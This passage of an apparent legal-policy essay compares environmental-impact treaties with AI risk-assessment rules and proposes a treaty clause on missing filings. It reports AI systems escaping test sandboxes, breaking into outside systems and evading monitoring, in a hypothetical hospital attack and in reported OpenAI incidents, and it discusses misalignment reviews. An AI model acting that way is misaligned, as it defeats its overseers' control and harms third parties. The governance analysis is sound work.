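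China recently went through this procedure for a summer research station at Cox Point in West Antarctica. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Call for public comment on proposed construction and operation* invited Australians to comment on the Chinese draft, and the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Notice of draft Comprehensive Environmental Evaluation* gave New Zealanders until 9 June 2025 to do so. By contrast, Argentina received the file on the Orion mill only after Uruguay had authorized the mill.

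Few projects receive this much scrutiny. By mid-2009 the Antarctic Treaty Secretariat had recorded 724 initial evaluations but only 19 comprehensive ones. Most Antarctic projects may be too small to need a comprehensive evaluation, but each state makes the first judgment about its own project, and a state that wants to avoid international review has a reason to call its project minor. The protocol does not define "minor or transitory". Australia, for example, used an initial evaluation for new water, power and mechanical services at its Davis station, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Environmental authorisation for Davis research station infrastructure upgrades*. That seems defensible for replacing old equipment at an existing station, but the division assessed its own project, though with help from science and ecology experts.

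The comprehensive evaluations may not change much either. Hemmings and Kriwoken, in *High level Antarctic EIA under the Madrid Protocol*, find signs that states often prepare them for administrative and diplomatic reasons rather than environmental ones, and that international scrutiny of the drafts may not significantly change what states do. This is a serious criticism because the procedure's main sanction is other governments' disapproval. But a state that expects criticism may improve its plans before it circulates a draft, and this would be hard to detect from the drafts.

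Enforcement depends mostly on national law, which varies. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency can find, with the National Science Foundation's agreement, that an operator's documents fall short of the protocol. China's legislature was still reviewing a draft law on Antarctic activities in June 2026. The draft would base legal liability partly on how severe the damage was, according to China Daily's *Draft Antarctic ecology law bolsters legal safeguards* (2026). An annex on liability for environmental emergencies is not yet in force, as the Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol* notes.

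The Antarctic protocol has two useful safeguards against missing records. States may inspect one another's stations and must let inspectors see the records that the protocol requires. If a state skips a comprehensive evaluation because of an emergency, it must notify the other states immediately and give them a full explanation of what it did within 90 days. Costa Rica would have struggled to meet this requirement, because it declared its emergency after starting its road.

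The newest of the treaties, the High Seas Treaty, covers the high seas and the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, nearly two-thirds of the world's ocean. States adopted it in 2023, and it entered into force on 17 January 2026, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026). It had 100 parties by 23 September, after Germany, Canada, Australia and others ratified it that week, according to the High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026).

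The conservation union IUCN (2026) explains that under the High Seas Treaty, when no other treaty or body has assessed an activity, the state with jurisdiction or control over it must screen it if it may have more than a minor or transitory effect or if its effects are "unknown or poorly understood". If the screening shows that the activity might cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes, the state must carry out a full environmental impact assessment. If it then allows the activity, it posts its decision and conditions on a shared public platform.

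Under the second trigger in the high seas agreement, not knowing what an activity will do is reason enough to check for risk. This is an important advance on the ICJ's 2015 judgment, which did not make failing to check a breach in itself.

The proposing state still does the checking. If it decides no EIA is necessary, it must publish its reasons, and another party has 40 days to register its views. The agreement's Scientific and Technical Body may then evaluate the potential impacts and make recommendations, but the proposing state can keep to its decision. The parties must also monitor authorized activities and review their impacts.

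There is no real record of compliance yet. According to the Institute for Security Studies, the parties will hold their first conference in New York on 11–22 January 2027, where they will establish the secretariat and set the terms of reference for the subsidiary bodies. Until then it is unclear how thoroughly anyone will review a state's decision that its project needs no assessment.

### When two states disagree about the risk

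The Espoo Convention, which mainly covers Europe, has a procedure for a state that suspects a risk but has not seen its neighbour's plans. The amended text is in the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017).

Under Article 2, a state must ensure that an EIA takes place "prior to a decision to authorize or undertake" a listed activity that is likely to cause significant harm across a border. The list has 22 entries, many with numerical thresholds. It includes pulp mills that produce at least 200 tonnes a day, and it includes roads only if they are motorways or express roads, or if they have four or more lanes for at least 10 kilometres.

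Costa Rica's Route 1856, which the country's lawyers said was not a highway, would probably have fallen outside the convention's entry for roads. Nicaragua could then have asked for talks about treating it as a listed activity, and could have pointed to the protected wetlands nearby, which are among the convention's suggested criteria. But the road would have been treated as listed only if Costa Rica agreed. A list avoids much of the argument between states about which projects count as risky, but it leaves out some risky ones.

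The convention also sets a minimum content for the EIA, which McIntyre found lacking in *Pulp Mills*. The study must cover several topics, including reasonable alternatives, the state of the affected environment, the methods and assumptions behind its predictions, and the gaps in knowledge. UNECE (2000) observed that this list sets the minimum only "in general terms", so a study can address every item and still be poor.

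An authority of the state planning the project judges the study. That state must send the documents to the affected state, consult it, take "due account" of its comments and give reasons for the final decision. National laws that protect trade secrets or national security still apply, so a state may be able to withhold some information.

The inquiry procedure starts earlier, when a state fears harm from a listed project and has received no notice of it. The two states must first exchange enough information to discuss whether significant harm is likely. If they cannot agree, either may put the question to a commission of three experts. Each state appoints one, and those two choose a president with no ties to either country. If one state refuses to take part, a UNECE official makes the missing appointments and the commission proceeds. Both states must supply all relevant documents, and everyone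 involved must protect confidential information. The commission has two months to give its opinion and can extend this by up to two more.

The ICJ took until five years after construction began to decide whether Costa Rica's road had been risky. Under the inquiry procedure, scientists could answer such a question within months, ideally before anyone builds. Romania used the procedure when Ukraine dug a shipping canal through the Danube delta. The commission concluded in 2006 that the canal was likely to have significant adverse effects across the border, but Ukraine had already opened the canal's first stage. The procedure cannot prevent a project if the neighbour learns of it too late, and the commission's opinion is only advisory.

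The parties also review one another's compliance, partly through regular reports. They describe this procedure as "non-adversarial and assistance-oriented", which probably makes states more willing to admit mistakes, but a state that refuses to correct its mistakes has little to fear.

### Permission and proof

All five sets of rules require something from the proponent before it acts. They differ in who judges the evidence and where the parties can take a dispute.

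| Rules | Who judges the assessment | If there is no assessment | Where a dispute can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Protocol | Usually the authority of the state where the waste is loaded | No permit, so no dumping | Arbitration, at either state's request after 12 months |
| Antarctic protocol | The state planning the activity, after others comment | The activity may not start, unless its impact is less than minor or transitory | Arbitration or the ICJ, at either state's request after 12 months |
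| Espoo Convention | The state planning the project | The state may not authorize a listed project likely to cause significant cross-border harm | Arbitration or the ICJ, if both states have accepted it in advance |
| High seas agreement | The state with jurisdiction or control | The state may not authorize an activity that needs an EIA | The procedures of the law of the sea convention |
| REACH | The European Chemicals Agency | No manufacture or sale, where registration is required | The agency's board of appeal and the courts |

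None of the four treaties assigns the burden of proof in a dispute between states. Arbitrators under the dumping protocol make their own rules of procedure. Antarctic arbitrators must satisfy themselves that a claim is "well founded in fact and law", but that wording does not relieve the claimant of its burden. Of the four effects a missing record can have, these treaties provide for the first, a breach, and also prohibit the party from going ahead. They do not require a tribunal to infer or presume harm.

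A permit rule can still make a case much easier for the claimant to win, because it changes what the claimant has to prove. Suppose state A lets a ship dump an unlisted chemical at sea. State B can prove a breach of the dumping protocol by showing what the ship dumped, without proving any harm. If A replies that the chemical was on the list and that it had issued a permit, A must prove both, under the ordinary rule that a party must prove what it asserts. Under customary law, B would have to convince the judges that the dumping carried a risk of significant harm before A was obliged to carry out any assessment.

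The advantage is smaller where the duty depends on a threshold. A state that complains that an Antarctic project had no comprehensive evaluation still has to show that the project was likely to have more than a minor or transitory impact, and the project's owner holds most of the evidence. The dumping protocol avoids that argument by banning the dumping of anything not on the list.

Negotiators seem to have been more willing to let arbitrators apply definite rules than the general duty of precaution. When a state joins the dumping protocol, it may declare that disputes over that duty can go to arbitration only with its consent. It cannot do the same for the ban on dumping unlisted waste. The distinction makes sense because a government can tell in advance whether a waste is on the list, but can hardly predict what three arbitrators will regard as sufficient "reason to believe" that a waste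 is likely to cause harm.

The Antarctic protocol also gives a claimant a better chance of stopping a project in time. Its arbitrators may order whatever measures they think appropriate to prevent serious harm to the Antarctic environment, even if the harm would not fall on the state that asks for them. In an urgent case, they must decide within two months of their chairperson's appointment.

States could have gone further and required whoever acts without an assessment to later disprove the damage. Their reluctance is understandable, because a reversed burden of proof could make a government pay for damage that nobody had traced to it. Under a permit rule, by contrast, the cost falls largely on the applicant, often a company, and a government that dislikes the result can usually ask for more studies.

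## What must states and companies already assess and record about AI risks?

No treaty like the Antarctic protocol requires a government to study an AI model before a company builds it. Any existing duty between states would therefore have to come from customary law, and how far that law covers AI is unsettled. The European Union and California already require companies to write risk assessments, and New York will from January 2027, but these rules serve regulators and the public rather than foreign governments.

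Suppose a company in state A trains a model to find flaws in software. During a test, AI agents running on the model escape their isolated environment and shut down hospitals in state B. If the duty of prevention covers AI, B can complain that A failed to take appropriate care. If the customary duty to carry out an EIA also covers AI, B can complain that nobody studied the danger beforehand.

### Does the duty of prevention cover AI?

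The argument for applying the Court's case law to AI begins with *Corfu Channel*, a case about naval mines. The Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights, a rule that does not mention the environment. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces the idea to a 1928 arbitration. It also cites the Court's later judgment on the hostages in Tehran, which held Iran responsible for failing to protect diplomats from attackers who were not state agents. A state could therefore be responsible for its own carelessness even if a private company trained the model.

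*Due Regard for Future Generations* (Foster, 2024) likewise describes a general obligation to protect other states' legal rights and interests. Foster thinks this obligation becomes more significant as the world's population becomes more interdependent.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result through human rights law, which requires states to protect life. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a natural disaster, so the threat need not come from a person. The article also relies on the Inter-American Court's view that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the cause lies on its territory. It concludes that this principle "clearly" covers any threat to life from a state's territory, including AI.

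"Clearly" is too strong, because the Inter-American Court was discussing environmental damage and some other courts have not followed it. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that young people in Portugal could not sue 32 other countries over their emissions, because those countries had no jurisdiction over them under the European Convention on Human Rights. Patients in B might face the same objection if they sued A.

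The argument that customary law does not cover AI is strongest for the duty to assess. As Völkerrechtsblog points out, all of the ICJ's judgments on the prevention of harm arose from environmental disputes. In *Pulp Mills* the Court based the customary duty to carry out environmental impact assessments on states' acceptance of that practice, and states have no comparable practice of assessing AI models for risks to their neighbours. The Court's 2025 climate opinion extended the duty of prevention beyond direct cross-border harm, but only to other environmental problems.

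The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention help B more in some respects. They are not a treaty, but lawyers often use them as evidence of customary law. Article 3 requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm or minimize its risk, and article 7 requires an assessment before a state authorizes a risky activity. The articles define harm to include harm to people and property, so B would not have to show pollution.

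But article 1 limits the articles to activities that may cause harm "through their physical consequences". The commission's commentary explains that this excludes, for example, the effects abroad of a state's monetary policy. It also says the articles cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons explodes by accident, because that risk comes from the material itself, but not the risk that somebody uses the weapons in a war.

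The articles would cover a data centre that overheats a shared river. The hospitals are a harder case because, although patients may die, the harm travels as code over a network and does not come from any physical property of A's computers. B could reply that agents escaping on their own are like the accidental explosion, since the danger comes from the activity itself. That reply would not help if a terrorist had used the model to design a pathogen, which is closer to somebody firing the stockpiled weapons.

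International law on cyber operations also gives B little support. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for unlawful acts by computer, but made this a voluntary norm. According to UNIDIR, a 2021 report explained that a state has the necessary knowledge when it is "aware or has been notified in good faith", and need not monitor all activity on its territory. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* finds no consensus on how due diligence applies to cyber operations. It adds that the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, a leading study of the law in this field, recognized a narrower duty than the one in environmental law, with no duty to prevent or even monitor.

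The general duty of prevention probably covers AI, since nothing in *Corfu Channel* depends on how the harm reaches its victims. It would be strange if A had to warn ships about mines but could ignore agents it knew were attacking B's hospitals. But a duty that depends on knowledge is of little use before the first attack. The customary EIA duty would fill this gap, but it probably does not yet extend to AI. B's best argument is that a careful government would not let a company train such a model without a study, so the missing study is evidence that A failed to exercise due diligence, rather than a separate breach.

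A may also prefer not to ask, since a report that the company's agents keep escaping would give it that knowledge. The duty in the climate opinion to seek out the science would help B, but B would have to persuade a court to apply that duty outside environmental law.

The International Law Commission may eventually clarify some of this. It took up due diligence in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, to lead the work, according to its summary, *Due diligence in international law* (2025). UNIDIR reports that in her first report she acknowledges that the legal character of due diligence is uncertain and proposes to look for elements common to all fields, possibly including information technology. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, she asks whether the ICJ has made room for a general customary duty not to harm other states' rights and interests,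 or has left due diligence as a standard that applies only to existing duties. On the second view, B would first have to find a duty that covers AI.

Even a favourable answer would not settle who pays for the hospitals. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that research on responsible AI has focused on identifying and preventing harm, and much less on compensation and liability, especially across borders.

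### The assessments that companies must write

The written rules are more definite. The table shows what each one requires. The number of operations in the second column is the amount of computing used to train a model.

| Rules | Trigger | Written record | When | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation, including evaluation results | Up to date while the model is on the EU market | The EU's AI Office, on request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
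| EU code of practice | The same models, if the company has signed | Safety framework and model report | Report normally due before the model goes on the market | The AI Office | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework and transparency report | Report due before or at deployment | The public, and a state office for risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
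| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Safety framework and transparency report | Report due before or at deployment | The public | $1 million per violation |
| Council of Europe convention | AI activities that may affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Documentation of risks and impacts | Throughout a system's life | Whomever national law names | None |

The EU's duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025. A company must evaluate its model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks.

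The Act also contains a rebuttable presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the stricter class. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may present evidence that its model is an exception. If the evidence is poor, the Commission can reject it and the stricter duties apply. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the model best, but it only determines which rules the company must follow, not whether the model has harmed anybody.

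Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that has not signed must show another adequate means of compliance. Of all these documents, the code's model report comes closest to a documented risk assessment, meaning a dated, written assessment of the dangers of a model or training run, completed before the activity begins. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, by what margin, and what could make that judgment wrong. McIntyre wanted minimum content of this kind for environmental impact assessments.

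The Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the Union's market and requires companies to assess risks "at Union level". This limitation would matter to B, because a study could satisfy the Act without considering hospitals outside the EU. By contrast, even Uruguay had accepted that an EIA must cover harm in other states.

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The definition does not restrict where the victims live, so harm to the hospitals in B could count.

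California requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for handling these risks. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The state therefore enforces commitments that the developer wrote itself, and it has less to enforce when the framework is vague. The ICJ similarly judged the Orion mill partly by Uruguay's own permit.

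New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's Department of Financial Services will write and enforce the detailed rules. The amendments copied the framework requirements and the definition of catastrophic risk from California, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The cap on penalties, given in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, is small for companies with revenues in the billions.

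Federal law may still override both state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted and shared with Congress. The bill would have displaced significant parts of state law.

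The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories on 15 June 2026, a month after the European Union ratified it. The convention can enter into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and a further wait of at least three months. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, still listed no date of entry into force in late June. To be in force in December, the convention would therefore need the last of the five ratifications by the end of August.

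The convention's duties fall on governments, which must adopt measures for assessing and documenting AI risks but may decide how. It excludes national defence, and its members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet in use.

### Dangers before release

An EIA must come before construction, but most of the AI rules set their main deadline at release. By then, the company has trained the model and may have been using it internally for months.

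An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that this gap is serious. During an internal test of hacking skills, the company's models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A duty to publish a report at release would therefore not have applied to it.

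The rules only partly cover companies' internal use of their models. The EU code calls for companies to run lighter evaluations at set points during development. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Californian and EU rules, applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight.

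Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, has criticized Anthropic's equivalent document for containing no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a reasonable aim when methods change every few months, but the July incident happened before release, when such a document binds nobody.

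Triggers based on computing are easy to check, like the Espoo Convention's threshold for pulp mills, but a company that learns to train models more efficiently may build a dangerous one below the limit. The EU partly solves this problem because it can also put a model in the stricter class based on its capabilities.

### How good are the documents?

The most detailed public example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The 186-page report covers three dangers: models that pursue aims their developers did not intend (misalignment), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It makes eight claims about misalignment, such as that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may detect tests more often than Anthropic believes.

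METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

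This result is worrying because Anthropic's conclusion may be right even though its reasons are weak. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, the conclusion might not hold for the next model. A court that checked only whether a report existed would miss this weakness.

METR's review was itself limited, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government that read only the public report would have judged the monitoring too favourably.

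METR had much more access for its second review, in November, which covered automated AI research and drew on extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nicaragua and Costa Rica similarly disagreed about whether a project was risky enough to require further study. If a company alone decides whether its model has crossed a threshold, it can easily avoid a duty that depends on that threshold, even when acting in good faith.

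Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing such documents is premature. She argues that companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies do report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on the tests.

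Her criticism explains much of the difference between these reports and the evidence in *Pulp Mills*. The judges in that case could compare a measured concentration with a limit that both countries had adopted. No such limit exists for the chance that a model deceives its developer. But an inspector doesn't need to settle the harder scientific questions to check some parts of an AI assessment, such as whether the company tested the model before using it, who signed the approval and whether the test environment had an internet connection.

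OpenAI wants to move towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, continues. This would require the record much earlier than the laws do. OpenAI admits that it is still working towards full safety cases, partly because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

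In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages for a model: research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to wider use. OpenAI's own safety group may check these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. The company says it may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short. OpenAI itself decides whether a model can move to the next stage, without needing approval from an outside authority.

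The same document contains a more precise record of an incident. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a badly configured service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. For a claimant, such a record could be more useful than a long forecast of risk, because it shows what the company knew and how quickly it acted.

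### What a foreign government can obtain

None of these rules gives B a right to the full assessment. B can read what A's company publishes, but companies may leave out a good deal. The New York law, for example, lets them redact a transparency report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They must justify the redactions and keep records, but these safeguards help New York's regulator more than a foreign government. California also exempts the summaries on internal use from its public records law.

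The EU's AI Office receives the code's model reports and must protect confidential information in them. The Commission can demand more documents and fine a company that withholds them, a stronger power than the ICJ has over a state that refuses to produce evidence. A government outside the EU cannot use that power and has no right to see what the Commission obtains.

The Council of Europe convention comes closest to an obligation between states. Its members must report to one another on how they apply it and exchange relevant information where appropriate. These reports cover the members' own laws and measures, not particular models. Members must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A member that suspected a neighbour's company of skipping an assessment could raise the matter at a meeting, but it could not demand the company's records, or take the neighbour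 to court without that state's consent.

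## Could an AI agreement make a missing risk assessment count as evidence?

No international agreement on AI gives a missing risk assessment any weight as evidence. The United States and China, which have the leading developers, have so far agreed on little more than talks. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November their presidents agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement.

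States could still adopt a rule that counts a missing risk assessment as evidence. In *Pulp Mills*, even Uruguay accepted that an express treaty provision could reverse the burden of proof, and giving weight to one missing document would be a smaller step.

### What the published drafts say about proof

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that national rules could require risk assessments and advance approval above a set amount of computing, and an International AI Agency could monitor those rules.

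*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that writers disagree about who should have to prove what. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", while Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous. This disagreement is about permission to train, but a treaty would also have to specify what one state must prove when it accuses another of violating it.

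*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) examines that question in much more detail. It comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Before any run above 10^22, a state must give a new technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation the run will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. If the state does not allow enough access to the data, the body may refuse permission, so a gap in the evidence can stop the run, as under the dumping protocol.

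The draft does not list a risk assessment among these documents. It relies mainly on a computing ceiling, based on the view that no one can yet judge the dangers of a larger run.

If one state suspects another of a breach, the accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If it stays silent, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, but the draft has no rule that silence implies guilt. The council may order an inspection based on "credible information", and the accused state must then open the site within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. This is a serious weakness, even though each country would also monitor the other through its intelligence services.

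The draft contains one strong presumption. If AI development exceeds the agreed limits without authorization, it "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The accuser must still show that the run took place, but need not prove what the developer intended. The draft does not mention a right to rebut this assumption. It also leaves unclear whether "limits" covers a run of 10^23 operations that a state could have reported but didn't.

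The assumption matters because the draft lets a state take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, where there is "credible evidence" of activities aimed at superintelligence. If the law already assumes that an oversized run has that aim, credible evidence of the run may be enough. The draft requires these actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, but it does not define "credible", and it uses the same word for an inspection and for an airstrike. An agreement that permits airstrikes should demand much stronger proof for them than for inspections.

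### A model clause

The clause below borrows from these drafts and from the environmental treaties. Its numbers are illustrative. An "H100-equivalent" is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

1. Each state shall declare every site in its territory with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and shall file a return for each site every 90 days, even if the site has trained nothing.
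2. Nobody may start a training run above 10^25 operations, at any site, until 30 days after the state has deposited a documented risk assessment with the Agency.
3. The assessment shall state who will train the model, where, and with how much computing. It shall describe the dangers considered, the evidence for each conclusion, the gaps in knowledge and the safeguards during training, and name the person who approved the run.
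4. The state shall update the assessment at fixed points during training and within four working days of any material change. It shall produce the assessment within five days of a request.
5. A panel of experts shall decide within the 30 days whether the assessment meets paragraph 3. If it does not decide in time, the run may start.
6. If a return or an adequate assessment is missing, training at the site shall stop until the state supplies it, and the Agency may inspect the site within 24 hours. Unless the state gives a good reason, a tribunal may count the gap as evidence that the site carried out a prohibited run. The gap is not evidence that the run caused harm.

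The first paragraph calls for returns from idle sites because a missing assessment would otherwise be very weak evidence. A government that had trained nothing would have no assessment to file, so it would look the same as one hiding a training run. The clause starts from sites because outsiders cannot count computing operations but may notice a large building full of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that such facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is actively hiding them.

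The threshold of 10^25 operations in paragraph 2 involves a trade-off. Scholefield and colleagues list proposed thresholds as low as 10^21. A low threshold covers more of the dangerous models but also small laboratories. By MIRI's estimate, 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 operations in around a week. Some owners of such machines would forget to file, and the more often innocent people forget, the weaker a missing file is as evidence. A higher threshold affects mainly large companies with lawyers who track deadlines.

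The threshold would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability drops to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^25 operations today would need about 10^24 in a little over two years. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil propose reviewing the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers propose doing so every couple of months.

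Paragraph 3 would be difficult to comply with, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The MIRI team writes that before a new AI is trained, no one can confidently predict what it will be able to do. A company would have to argue from earlier models and smaller trial runs, and then say when it will pause to test the new one. The updates in paragraph 4 are therefore as important as the original document. The four-day limit comes from ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, which proposes it for material changes in how far companies have automated their AI research.

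The dated deposit prevents the problem Costa Rica had in the case about its road, when its lawyers described a preliminary assessment that they could not produce. It also stops a government from writing the assessment after an accident and backdating it.

The panel in paragraph 5 would decide whether the file is complete and reasoned. It would not certify that the run is safe, which the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has said current evaluations cannot do. For reviews within the United States, Third Way's *Check Before Launch* suggests either a government centre or private "independent verification organizations", but a rival government probably wouldn't trust either. The Espoo Convention's inquiry commissions are a better model, because they have one expert from each state and a president from neither.

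### What a missing file would prove

Suppose A and B have signed this agreement, which also bans some training runs. B's intelligence service thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a banned run is under way at a data centre in A. B asks for the site's file, and there isn't one. How much more suspicious should B be?

The answer depends on how often guilty and innocent sites lack a risk assessment. Imagine 100 data centres under the same suspicion, of which, on average, 20 are carrying out a banned run. Suppose 60 per cent of the guilty sites have no assessment and the rest have filed a false one, while 10 per cent of the innocent sites have none. Then 12 guilty sites and 8 innocent ones lack an assessment, so the chance that a site without an assessment is guilty rises from 20 to 60 per cent.

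Now suppose 40 per cent of compliant sites also have no file. Then 44 sites have no file, and 12 of them are non-compliant, so the chance that a site without a file is non-compliant is only about 27 per cent.

| How often compliant sites lack a file | Guilty sites without a file | Compliant sites without a file | Chance that a site without a file is guilty |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 12 | 0.8 | 94% |
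| 10% | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| 40% | 12 | 32 | 27% |
| 60% | 12 | 48 | 20% |

The guilty sites behave the same way in every row. Only how often compliant sites lack files changes, and that determines whether a missing file is strong evidence or worthless. In the last row, the two groups lack files equally often, so B learns nothing from a missing file. In *Diallo*, the Court made a similar comparison with other expulsion orders.

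This is a good reason not to apply the inference from the first day. In an agreement's early years, many governments would miss deadlines through confusion or lack of staff. The Agency could publish the share of sites that file on time, and the parties could agree that tribunals may draw the inference only once that share passes, say, 95 per cent.

The result also depends on B's initial suspicion. If B had put the chance of cheating at 5 per cent, a missing file would raise it only to 24 per cent, even if compliant sites file 90 per cent of the time. B should therefore not treat every late file as a sign of cheating. At the same filing rate, submitting a file helps A by lowering B's original suspicion from 20 to 10 per cent.

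A figure of 60 per cent would satisfy a tribunal that asks only whether a banned run is more likely than not. It would fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and probably of the "high level of certainty" that the ICJ required in 2007 for the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide in Bosnia. A figure of 27 per cent would fail all three tests but could still justify sending inspectors.

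The ICJ has never attached percentages to its standards. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) proposes percentages for the related problem of how sure a military commander should be that digital evidence is authentic before acting on it. The commander would need to be 70 per cent sure for a reversible response without physical force, 85 per cent sure for an attack in an uninhabited area and 95 per cent sure for an attack in a populated one. If an AI agreement used the same scale, a missing file would not justify even the mildest of these responses in either version of the example.

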